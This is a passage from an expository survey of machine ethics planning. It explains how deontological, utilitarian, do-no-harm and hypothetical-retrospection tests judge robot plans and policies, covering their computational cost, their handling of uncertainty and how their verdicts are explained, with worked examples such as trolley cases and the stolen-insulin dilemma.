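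Utilitarian judgements are manageable for small tasks. Ten true-or-false variables give at most 1,024 states, and a program can visit all of them. But if the common belief about these complexity classes is right, the results imply that no program can guarantee a quick and exact verdict from these tests on every plan.

### Finding a plan instead of judging one

To pass the deontological test, a planner can remove every action with a negative value from the task and then plan as usual. Finding a permissible plan is therefore about as hard as ordinary planning, although checking one is trivial. To pass the utilitarian test, the planner has to look for the best state it can reach. Lindner and colleagues compare this to over-subscription planning, in which an agent cannot achieve all its goals and has to choose which to pursue.

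Harm is harder to handle, because the agent may cause it early in a plan and repair it later. *The first law of robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed two rules. The strict one forbids even harm that the agent later heals. It suits a search well, because once a step causes harm, the planner can abandon every plan that begins with the same steps. The looser rule compares the final state with the starting one, so it doesn't need runs with skipped actions either, but it misses a harm that was present at the start if the agent removes it and then brings it back.

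Benninger built a planner for Lindner and colleagues' version of do-no-harm using A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Benninger adds a penalty for every bad fact that the agent could have avoided by skipping steps, so the planner tries harmless partial plans earlier. It cannot discard a harmful partial plan, because a later step might undo the harm. When a plan reaches the goal, the planner applies the full do-no-harm test and continues searching if the plan fails.

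Benninger tried this on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares, with two additions. A cat dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. In the third of four puzzles, an ordinary planner found a five-step solution that kills the cat, while sparing the cat took 22 steps. The fourth puzzle added a train crash that the player could not prevent. These are the search times without any estimate of the remaining cost:

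| Method | Cat only | Cat and unavoidable crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore harm | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| Penalise every bad fact, test finished plans | 0.168 s | 744 s |
| No penalty, test finished plans | 0.216 s | 851 s |
| Penalise exactly the avoidable harms | More than an hour | More than an hour |

Both puzzles required a plan of 22 steps, but the second search took roughly 4,000 times as long. In the puzzle with only the cat, the right plan ends without harm and passes immediately. In the puzzle with the crash, the planner had to check 4,194,304 selections to establish that the player could not have prevented the crash. Rejecting bad plans was much quicker. The planner without a penalty considered more than 4,600 finished plans for the fourth puzzle, and could reject nearly all of them at once because the cat would have lived if the player had done nothing.

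The crude penalty also outperformed the exact one, because the planner can avoid a harm without computing who caused it. Benninger suggests forbidding temporary harm, as Weld and Etzioni's strict rule does, so that the planner could permanently discard harmful search paths. This would speed up the search, but it would change the principle and could rule out repairing the gas valve.

### A rescue by accident

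Another of Benninger's examples raises a doubt about the test. A crate stands on the track, and a train will hit it after three steps if nobody moves it. The player takes two steps right and pushes a different crate up onto its marked square. The train crashes, as it would have if the player had stayed still.

Now suppose the program skips the player's first step. The player is then one square further left, and the same push moves the crate off the track, so the train doesn't crash. Since skipping an action would have prevented the harm, the plan fails the do-no-harm test. (The player would be standing on the track when the train arrived, but the model has no fact for that.)

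Benninger treats this verdict as correct but objects that the planner may fail to reach it. The planning software splits "step right" into a separate action for each pair of squares. Once the player misses a step, the later actions no longer fit the player's position, so the program skips them too and the plan passes. Benninger rewrote the actions to avoid this, but preparing the small example then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so the timed puzzles use the original actions.

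The original verdict seems right, because the player didn't cause the crash and could have prevented it with those actions only by making a lucky mistake. A critic could fairly blame the player for not clearing the track on purpose, but that is a failure to help, which the do-no-harm test isn't meant to cover. The test needs to consider partial plans to catch the robot that repairs a valve and then breaks it, but as it stands it also counts partial plans that would prevent harm only by accident.

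### Prices and ranked values

Another approach is to translate the moral rules into action costs and use an ordinary planner to look for the plan with the lowest total cost. Martin Jedwabny did this with ranked ethical rules. The translation preserves the ranking only if one breach of a higher rule has a higher cost than all the breaches of lower rules that a plan could contain combined. If a plan can break at most 12 minor rules and each breach has a cost of 1, breaking a major rule must have a cost of at least 13.

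Some breaches, such as leaving a door open, can be judged only at the end of a plan. A modeller can handle these by adding final actions that incur a cost for any breach that remains. But action costs do not suit the do-no-harm test, because whether a harm was avoidable depends on what would have happened in other runs, and a planner that sums the costs of one plan does not track them.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, keep the ranking explicit. They write values as formulas about the whole course of a plan and use lower-ranked values only to break ties between plans that do equally well on higher ones. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its highest value is never to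 do anything dangerous, and its next is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

The robot also has a setting for where its goals rank among its values. If the goals come last, it asks politely. For an urgent delivery, someone can rank the goals above not annoying people, and the robot then uses the horn. Near the operating theatre it still asks, because avoiding danger ranks above the goals. Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting the setting so that nobody can rank the goals above safety.

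Comparing two given plans in this system takes polynomial time, since the program runs each plan once and checks which values that plan satisfies. Deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the utilitarian test. Grandi and colleagues also acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees, such as keeping noise down.

### When no plan passes

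The Asimovian test can leave an agent with no permissible option, as it does in the switch case, while the utilitarian test always permits something because at least one outcome is the best available.

When no plan satisfies all of an agent's values, the agent can give up some of them. Grandi and colleagues call this situation a moral conflict and prove that detecting one is PSPACE-complete. They then ask which values the agent should keep. If it holds the values "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" and cannot respect both, giving up as few values as possible makes killing someone and leaving the door open equally good solutions. Ranking the first value above the second solves this case.

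Ranking does not settle conflicts between values of the same rank. Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans in such conflicts. The first works like the Pareto test, so a plan is better only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. Neither option at the switch is better by this test. The second counts the satisfied values. It favours pulling the switch if the modeller has written a separate value for each person's survival, but gives a tie if one value covers all five.

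Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), rank the plans themselves. Each ethical rule has a severity, and according to Lindner and colleagues, the program orders plans by their worst violation. Suppose an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing either in a field, where it will break a fence, ruin a crop and damage a shed, or on a road, where it will injure a driver. If injuring a person is more severe than any damage to property, the aircraft lands in the field.

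Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, instead describes the program as choosing the plan that violates the fewest ethical concerns. By itself, that criterion would send the aircraft to the road, where it breaks one rule instead of three. Ordering plans by their worst violation gives the more sensible result here. But unless the program also counts, this ordering cannot separate one death from five, so it gives a tie at the switch. It also cannot separate the push from the pull, because the worst violation in both is a death. Lindner and colleagues note that this method looks deontological but judges plans by their consequences, and that it does not distinguish causing harm from using harm as a means.

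In their 2016 paper, Dennis and colleagues also check that the aircraft's program obeys the ranking. They use model checking, in which software explores every situation that can arise in a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings. If the check succeeds, the aircraft never chooses a plan when the ranking favours another available one, at least in the situations the model covers. The check does not show that the ranking itself is good.

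Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context, foreseen by the designers, and only one applicable plan. The objection about context is fair, since the model can leave out a second runway or a crowd in the field. The objection about a single plan is harder to understand, because a ranking is useful only when there are several plans to choose from.

### Moral reasoning on a budget

A robot may have to act before it can finish any of these computations. A self-driving ambulance, for example, cannot spend twelve minutes proving that a crash is unavoidable. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, asks what kinds of moral machines are possible given the limits of computation, and discusses the resulting trade-off between making the best decision and making a fast one.

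*Bounded Morality* formalizes this trade-off. An agent has to decide how many people and relationships to represent (breadth) and how many steps ahead to look (depth). The computation needed to follow one course of action is at least proportional to breadth times depth. In the simplest version of the model, an agent with a fixed amount of computation that doubles the breadth has to roughly halve the depth. Choosing between courses of action can take far more computation, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth. It may grow only polynomially if each person affects only a few others.

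A small example shows how a limited budget can change a decision. An online network has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment, which spreads. The table gives the total value of each choice, and higher is better:

| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
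|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector too, but one who looks ten steps ahead will not. Simplifying the description can distort the decision just as much. If it treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, the moderator can no longer sanction the extremists alone. Similarly, in a planning task, someone who shortens the description or looks fewer steps ahead to make a verdict easier to compute may get the opposite verdict.

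*Bounded Morality* also interprets moral theories as strategies for saving effort. For example, utilitarians consider many people but use a simple sum, while deontologists use rules to eliminate most options before comparing the rest. This fits the fact that the deontological test takes little computation, but a deontologist would reject the explanation, because on that view pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong even for an agent with unlimited time to work out the consequences. The model starts from a correct measure of total welfare and treats every departure from it as an error, so it assumes consequentialism, which deontologists dispute.

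## Plans with uncertain outcomes and conflicting theories

Lindner and colleagues' tests for plans assume that each action has one known result and that one moral principle applies. Real tasks often violate both assumptions. A lever can jam or a patient can refuse a drug, and the people who own, regulate and live with a robot may disagree about which principle it should follow.

### From plans to policies

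Suppose the lever at the switch is rusty, so that each pull moves it only seven times in ten, and the trolley is far enough away to allow two pulls. A pull that works moves the lever to the other side, so a bystander who decides in advance to pull twice may undo a successful first pull with the second. The bystander does better with an instruction for each situation that may arise, such as "pull again only if the lever has not moved". Planning researchers call such a set of instructions a policy.

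| What the bystander does | Chance that the trolley goes to the side track | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls once | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Pulls twice in any case | 0.42 | −0.64 |
| Pulls, and pulls again only if the lever has not moved | 0.91 | 3.28 |

The expected value is the average of the possible final values, weighted by their probabilities. Here the final state is worth 4 if the lever ends up on the left and −4 otherwise.

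The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number for each such step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, a policy gives an action for every state s and time t, and the expected value of following it from there is:

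V(s, t) = the sum, over every possible next state s′, of P(s′) × [R(s′) + V(s′, t + 1)]

P(s′) is the probability that the chosen action leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward for that step. To find the best policy, a program starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the action with the highest expected value in each state. It therefore doesn't have to list every policy, and there are more than a million of them even with only two actions and 20 combinations of state and time.

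The tests for causing harm are harder to extend to uncertain outcomes. They compare a plan with a rerun in which the agent skips some actions, but chance events may also turn out differently in the rerun. The modeller then has to decide whether the agent caused a harm that disappeared because of better luck.

### Expected value and its critics

The obvious way to extend the utilitarian test to uncertain outcomes is to permit a policy if no other policy has a higher expected value. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025), most work in machine ethics either uses this rule or ignores chance. The rule needs only one number per outcome, and an agent that makes many similar decisions will do best on average by following it.

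The expected-value test can have disturbing results for single decisions. Suppose the heavy man on the footbridge has only a one-in-four chance of stopping the trolley. If the push works, the final state is worth 4. If it fails, six people are dead and the state is worth −1 − 5 = −6. The expected value of pushing is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−6) = −3.5, compared with −4 for doing nothing. The test therefore requires a push that will most likely just add a sixth death. With these values, it requires pushing whenever the man's chance of stopping the trolley is above one in five.

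Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, objects that the method treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as equivalent to the certain death of one person, which leaves no room for extra caution about rare catastrophes. As risk analysts usually apply it, the method also ignores whether the people at risk consented and whether the risk is fairly shared. Hansson adds that people abandon this reasoning after an accident. The company responsible seldom defends the accident as acceptable given the overall benefits, and instead says it should have done more or blames somebody else. This is weak evidence against the reasoning, because such a defence would be bad publicity even if it were correct.

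Putting all values on one scale is also difficult, as it already is for any test that adds up harms. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) takes an example from Hansson in which someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly worth more than the apple, but nobody can say how many times more, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 does not make the apples noticeably more attractive.

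Rules that forbid certain acts are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A rule against any action that might kill someone would forbid driving a car. A modeller can instead forbid only actions whose probability of killing someone exceeds a limit, but then has to choose the limit. Kolker and colleagues note that raising the limit when the benefits are larger soon turns the rule into a complicated form of utilitarianism.

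### Looking back from every outcome

Hansson's alternative is a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, the agent imagines having chosen each option and reached each of its possible outcomes. For each outcome, the agent asks whether the choice was morally acceptable, given what the agent knew when choosing. The right option is one that is acceptable from the viewpoint of all its possible outcomes.

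This differs from avoiding regret. A person who declines to invest in a risky company may regret it when the company booms, even though declining was right given the information available. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory owner installs a fire alarm but not a much more expensive sprinkler system. If the building burns, the owner can still defend the decision, because a fire was improbable and paying for sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. The owner is considering what could have happened as well as what did.

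Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. The agent judges these futures by its current moral values, even if it expects those values to change. It also judges the course of events, so a harm that somebody later repairs still counts.

Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program for choosing a single action, and in 2025 extended it to policies. The program starts with an argument for each outcome of each policy, which says that choosing the policy was right and led to this outcome with this probability. It then looks for justified objections to these arguments. An outcome of another policy supplies an objection if the answer to two critical questions is yes:

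1. Did the outcome under examination violate a moral theory when the other outcome did not?
2. At the time of the decision, was the chosen policy expected to violate that theory more than the other policy?

Under utilitarianism, question 1 is whether the other outcome was better, and question 2 is whether the other policy had a higher expected value. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing but could have had an apple, so the answer to question 1 is yes. But the toss had the higher expected value, so the answer to question 2 is no and the objection fails. Someone who took the apple missed a good chance of something much better, so an objection to that choice succeeds. The program therefore recommends tossing the coin.

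A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in an outcome with a justified objection. The program looks for a policy with a non-acceptability of zero and, if there is none, takes the one with the lowest.

In such dilemmas, Hansson would instead choose the option whose worst outcome is the least unacceptable. Suppose one plan for a hospital robot has a 1% chance of killing a patient through an indefensible gamble, while another has a 50% chance of waking a patient unnecessarily. If no third plan exists, Hansson's rule selects the second, while Kolker and colleagues' rule selects the first because indefensible outcomes are less likely under it. Their program treats all justified objections alike, however serious, so it is less cautious than Hansson wanted.

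It also gives the same verdicts as maximizing expected value when utilitarianism is the only theory. A policy with the highest expected value has a non-acceptability of zero because no other policy had better prospects, which settles question 2. Every policy with a lower expected value has at least one outcome worse than some outcome of the best policy, so it faces a justified objection. So the bystander with a one-in-four chance of stopping the trolley must still push.

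The 2023 version partly remedies this by sorting values into classes, with the holiday in a higher class than the apple, so that no number of apples equals a holiday. But Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that a higher class takes priority however small the probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday would outrank an apple every day for life. The 2023 version also accepts words instead of exact probabilities, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 percentage points.

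### The stolen insulin

The procedure matters more when several theories apply. Kolker and colleagues' main example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery comes in two hours.

If Hal waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death counts −10. The expected value of stealing is:

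0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

The expected value of waiting is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. A utilitarian would steal. The other theory is an absolute rule against stealing, on which any chance of breaking the law is wrong. The program finds these objections:

| Policy and outcome | Probability | Value | Utilitarian objection | Objection from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: Hal survives | 0.16 | 0 | No | No |
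| Wait: Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Wait: Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Steal: both live | 0.60 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Steal: only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal: only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal: both die | 0.10 | −20 | No | Yes |

If Hal waits and dies, the utilitarian objection is justified, because stealing the insulin had better prospects and both could have lived. If he steals and Carla dies, there is no utilitarian objection, because waiting had worse prospects. But every outcome of stealing breaks the rule, so the non-acceptability of stealing is 1. The non-acceptability of waiting is lower, at 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, so the program selects waiting.

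Hal could also wait for an hour and steal the insulin if he is still alive. This plan has an expected value of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. Waiting doesn't help, because he either dies in the first hour, in which case stealing at once would have been better, or survives and breaks the rule.

The people responsible for a system can also rank the theories. A lower-ranked theory then cannot support an objection to a policy that a higher-ranked theory prefers. Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks higher and waits if the rule does, because in each case that policy has a non-acceptability of zero.

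Giving the theories equal rank favours the rule in this example, although it seems neutral. A policy that is certain to break an absolute rule always scores 1, whatever good it does. Waiting scores less than 1 as long as Hal has any chance of surviving, so waiting would still have the better score if that chance were one in a million. On the footbridge, where the push is certain to stop the trolley, pushing scores 1 under a rule against it, and doing nothing scores 1 under utilitarianism. The two options therefore tie, and the tie can be broken only by ranking one theory above the other.

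The method of counting objections can also change the verdict. In their worked example, Kolker and colleagues count each outcome with an objection once, which gives 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing. Their printed formula instead multiplies an outcome's probability by the number of objections to it. Each outcome of stealing faces three objections, one from each outcome of waiting, so stealing scores 3, while waiting still scores 0.84. If the modeller splits "both live" into four outcomes, one for each kind of weather, each death from waiting faces four utilitarian objections instead of one. Waiting then scores 3.36, and the program selects stealing. A verdict should not depend on how finely the modeller describes the weather, so counting each outcome with an objection once is better.

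### Results and running times

For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues used a longer version of the story. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and in each ten-minute step without insulin Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying. On the way to Carla's house there is a 0.2 chance that someone catches him and he has to wait under arrest. He may leave Carla a large sum of money, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small sum, which has a 0.1 chance. Without her insulin, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step. Hal's life and Carla's life count as two separate theories.

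| Theories and their ranking | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 |
| Both lives and the rule against stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a rule requiring compensation equal, Carla's life below them | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their definitions point to outcomes in which Carla dies. If Hal dies after stealing, there is no justified objection on his behalf, because waiting would have given him worse prospects. If Carla dies, there is one on hers, because waiting would have given her both a better outcome and better prospects. This explains why the figure falls to zero when Hal's life ranks first, since that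 ranking blocks objections on Carla's behalf.

Here the program chooses stealing even when the rule has equal rank, although it chose waiting in the short version. Hal's chance of surviving 20 steps without insulin is about one in 90 million, so waiting almost always ends in an outcome with an objection. Stealing usually fails before Hal has taken anything, and an outcome without a theft does not break the rule. Adding the rule therefore raises the non-acceptability of stealing by only 0.128, the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest once (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4). The policy scores well partly because the theft is unlikely to succeed, which would not count in Hal's favor under a moral theory concerned with what he sets out to do.

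Kolker and colleagues write that non-acceptability partly recovers when the rule allows stealing with compensation. That comparison is confounded because Carla's life is also ranked below Hal's in the run with compensation, and that ranking alone had reduced non-acceptability to zero.

The planner first searches for policies that no other policy beats on every consideration, which eliminates any policy that is worse for both Hal and Carla. It then lists the outcomes of the remaining policies and applies the two questions. The runs took 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, and a separately posted version of the paper by Kolker and colleagues gives times of 52.1 to 77.0 milliseconds.

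These times are short because the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. The search still visited 84% of them, or 95% when it also considered costs. A policy can have exponentially many outcomes, and the program compares the outcomes of every remaining policy with those of the others. Kolker and colleagues therefore expect time and memory use to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical attention. Standard techniques for keeping fewer policies may discard the one that the two questions would have selected.

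The planner can also handle ordinary goals and costs. A program that manages a company's investments ethically might give to charity until the company is bankrupt, because each donation is good. Kolker and colleagues therefore set a budget for the total cost of a policy, find the policies within it that have the lowest non-acceptability, and choose the one that costs least. A policy can depend on the time as well as the state, so the program can make some donations and then stop.

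### Doing the task within a moral limit

A system can also treat morality as a condition that every acceptable policy must meet. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), describe systems that look for the policy with the highest task reward among those that satisfy a moral principle, which classifies each policy only as moral or immoral. They keep the principle separate from the reward because small changes to a reward can have large and unexpected effects on behaviour.

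They offer three simplified principles, each named after a theory in moral philosophy:

- **Divine command theory:** the policy must have no chance at all of leading to a forbidden state.
- **Prima facie duties:** neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total of penalties must stay within a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** in each state, the policy must choose an action that a moral example to follow has taken in that state.

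Svegliato and colleagues tested these on a simulated self-driving car that had to reach its destination quickly but drive considerately near pedestrians. They measured the "price of morality", which is how much task value the car gives up by following the principle. On one of three routes, the car lost 14.55% when the principle forbade hazardous speeds, and 21.13% when it also forbade normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Tripling the tolerance for neglected duties reduced the loss from 16.07% to 7.91%. The largest loss was 94.43%, on another route, when the car had to imitate drivers who avoid highways and crowded places.

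They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a moral requirement in two ways, by changing the car's reward and writing duties with penalties. With duties, every expert produced a policy that met the requirement and was as fast as the requirement allowed, in 24 minutes on average. With rewards, most of the policies were too slow or broke the requirement, and the work took 45 minutes on average. The group was small, but the result supports keeping moral requirements separate from the car's reward.

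One part of the requirement allowed the car to drive too fast for the conditions at most once per trip on average. A car that did so ten times on one trip in ten, and never on the others, would comply. Limits on averages also favor randomness, since a car can reach the limit exactly by speeding with some probability, as one of the simulated cars did. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

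A system of this kind may find that no policy is moral. In the switch case, if any death is a forbidden state, pulling the lever and leaving it alone both fail, as they do on the Asimovian test. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and say that its developer should reconsider the moral implications, and may adjust the model or the principle if that seems safe. Kolker and colleagues say their method has the advantage of always returning the best available policy. Finding no moral policy is useful during development, because it exposes a conflict that a ranking or a probability might hide, but a car already on the road needs a policy to follow.

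The two methods also choose differently among acceptable policies. Svegliato and colleagues' car picks the fastest moral policy, even if a slightly slower one is much safer. Kolker and colleagues' planner minimizes non-acceptability within the budget and uses cost only to break ties. An engineer will probably prefer the first method for a delivery robot that must do its job within certain moral limits, while the second suits decisions that are mainly moral.

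Later work changes what the condition can express. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) writes the condition as a formula in a logic of obligations, and a program looks for the highest-reward policy that satisfies it. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, adds principles for cases that require a moral community, the set of individuals who count morally.

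### When the values themselves are uncertain

All these methods treat moral values as known and only the outcomes as uncertain. HERA, the software library for robots, also covers the opposite case. Lindner and colleagues give the robot several models of the same situation, each with different moral values, and a probability for each model.

In one deliberately absurd example, a robot can either bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. A cake is worth 1 or −1 and the three deaths are worth 3 or −3, which gives four models that the robot initially considers equally likely. It assumes that people praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and condemn something with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 if it is not. Seeing someone praise a cake therefore raises its probability that cakes are good from 0.5 to 0.8,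 and seeing someone condemn a death does the same for its probability that deaths are bad.

The robot can now add up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits an action. Lindner and colleagues call the total its belief in permissibility:

| Principle and action | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
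| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Praise for the cake does not change the utilitarian figures, because the deaths matter more than the cake in every model. Whatever the cake is worth, killing is better than baking if deaths are good, and baking is better if deaths are bad. Under double effect, the praise immediately makes baking more acceptable, because that principle requires the outcome to be good overall, not the best available.

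A degree of belief that an action is permissible doesn't reflect how much is at stake. After the praise for the cake, the utilitarian belief in permissibility is still 0.50 for both actions, but the expected value of baking has risen to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the expected value of killing is still 0. A utilitarian who considered the size of a possible mistake would already bake. Even after both observations, a belief of 0.20 that killing three people is permissible doesn't justify taking the chance. The robot also learns only what people praise, so it will absorb their prejudices along with their values.

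Lindner and colleagues do not combine the principles into one answer. Averaging the theories' results, weighted by each theory's probability of being correct, would be difficult because a utilitarian test scores a plan while a deontological one only passes or fails it. Someone would have to decide how much a broken duty should lower the score. Kolker and colleagues report that Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, who had theories vote on a system's actions, struggled with this problem.

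Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that several conflicting positions can be morally acceptable in one case, because morality itself contains more than one kind of consideration. On this view, moral disagreement is not mainly uncertainty about which theory is correct, and a probability that utilitarianism is true would measure nothing. Yaacov also objects to systems that consult several theories and then use a ranking to choose which one determines the verdict.

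In Yaacov's example, a care robot's patient, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and is physically resisting essential treatment. Concern for the consequences favours sedation, respect for autonomy counts against force, and virtue ethics calls for empathy and trust. The robot gives him the smallest dose of sedative that relieves his distress, guides him gently and reassures him.

The criticism applies to a strict ranking, under which the slightest advantage according to the top theory outweighs any loss according to the others. It applies less when the theories rank equally, because each can support objections to any policy. The example is appealing because of the option of a small dose and gentle guidance, but a program that compares policies can choose that option only if the modeller has included it among the robot's actions.

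## Explaining a verdict and checking that it is right

A program can reach a good verdict for a bad reason, so people who agree with a verdict need an explanation as much as people who don't. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that moral limits on a machine's behaviour do not by themselves justify trusting it when it acts on incomplete information. Their example is a hospital robot that answers calls from three patients, knowing only how likely each possible reason for a call is. Suppose it leaves to recharge its battery because the latest call is probably a request for water, but the patient needs resuscitating. An onlooker cannot tell whether the robot made a reasonable guess, followed a bad principle or malfunctioned.

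### Extracting a reason from a test

When a test is a logical formula, a program can find the reason for a verdict in the formula. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, imagine a care robot that wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. They mark lying as bad and begging as neutral. The deontological test requires that no action in the plan is bad, and a plan that includes the lie fails only because of Bad(lying). The program therefore reports that the plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad. It leaves out Frank's health, which cannot affect this verdict.

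Other tests need more work. Lindner and Möllney use a trolley case with one person on each track. Person 1 is in the trolley's path, and person 2 is on the side track. The do-no-harm test on an action is:

the action is permissible if and only if, for every consequence c, c is not bad or the action does not cause c

The program could explain a verdict by reading out this formula for the death and survival of each person, but that would take eight separate statements. It looks for shorter reasons of two kinds:

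- A **sufficient reason** is a smallest set of statements that guarantees the verdict, whatever else is true.
- A **necessary reason** is a smallest statement that has to be true for the verdict to stand.

To find the sufficient reasons, the program uses a SAT solver to list the combinations of statements that make the formula true. It removes statements from each combination until it can't remove any more without losing the guarantee of the verdict, and keeps the reasons that are true in the case at hand. If the verdict is "impermissible", it does the same with the negated formula.

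The sufficient reason for the verdict on pulling the lever is that person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. If either part were false, pulling would be permissible, so each part is also a necessary reason. The verdict on refraining has two sufficient reasons. The first is that refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival. The second is that refraining does not cause person 1's death and person 2's survival is not bad. Both include the statement that refraining does not cause person 1's death, which is also a necessary reason. Lindner and Möllney adapt the idea of such shared statements from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes, and prefer them because they are short and to the point.

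Sometimes there is no such statement. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. An explanation that mentioned only one death would be true, but changing the plan to prevent that death would not change the verdict. Krarup and colleagues, who extended the method to whole plans in 2022, therefore also report the smallest set of facts that covers every sufficient reason. If a plan contains a lie and a theft, the program can give either one as the reason for the verdict and list both as the things to remove.

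The search can be slow because a formula may have exponentially many smallest reasons. Lindner and Möllney's program explained the do-no-harm verdict on refraining very quickly but took several minutes to explain the double-effect verdict on the same case.

A correct reason can also be a poor explanation. A listener who doesn't know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death counts against an action, and the program cannot answer. Lindner and Möllney also mention an example by the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. The visitor could truthfully say that visiting is not bad, but the friend would expect to hear that the visitor cares. Any test for permissibility can show why an action is allowed but not why it is worth doing.

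### Why this plan and not that one?

People who ask why a program chose a plan often have another plan in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the two. In Krarup and colleagues' system, the user names an action that the plan should have included or left out, and picks a moral principle. The program adds both to the planning task as requirements and searches for a new plan. For do-no-harm, it adds a fact for each possible harm that records whether an action in the plan produced it. The new goal requires every harm to be either absent or not produced by the plan. If no plan meets both requirements, the program drops the principle, finds a plan that follows the user's suggestion and explains why that plan is impermissible.

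In one example, a railway conductor asks why the program advises against pulling the lever, and chooses the do-no-harm principle. The program answers that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, while pulling is impermissible because it causes the one death. The conductor then asks the same question under utilitarianism. The program answers that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, while pulling is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one.

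The second answer is misleading because it switches principles halfway through. Utilitarianism forbids refraining here, but a conductor who reads only this answer could conclude that both options are acceptable. To show what a principle implies, the program has to apply it to both plans.

### Do the explanations help?

Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations in an online experiment. They recruited 300 people and excluded those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty, which left 245. Each participant read the switch case and a robot's judgement about pulling the lever. The judgement came with one of six explanations, based on three principles, each in a short and a contrastive form:

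| Principle | Short explanation | Added in the contrastive form |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Pulling is permissible because it is not bad in itself | Refraining is permissible too, for the same reason |
| Utilitarianism | Pulling is permissible because saving five is better than saving one | Refraining is impermissible because saving one is worse |
| Do-no-harm | Pulling is impermissible because it causes the one death | Refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths |

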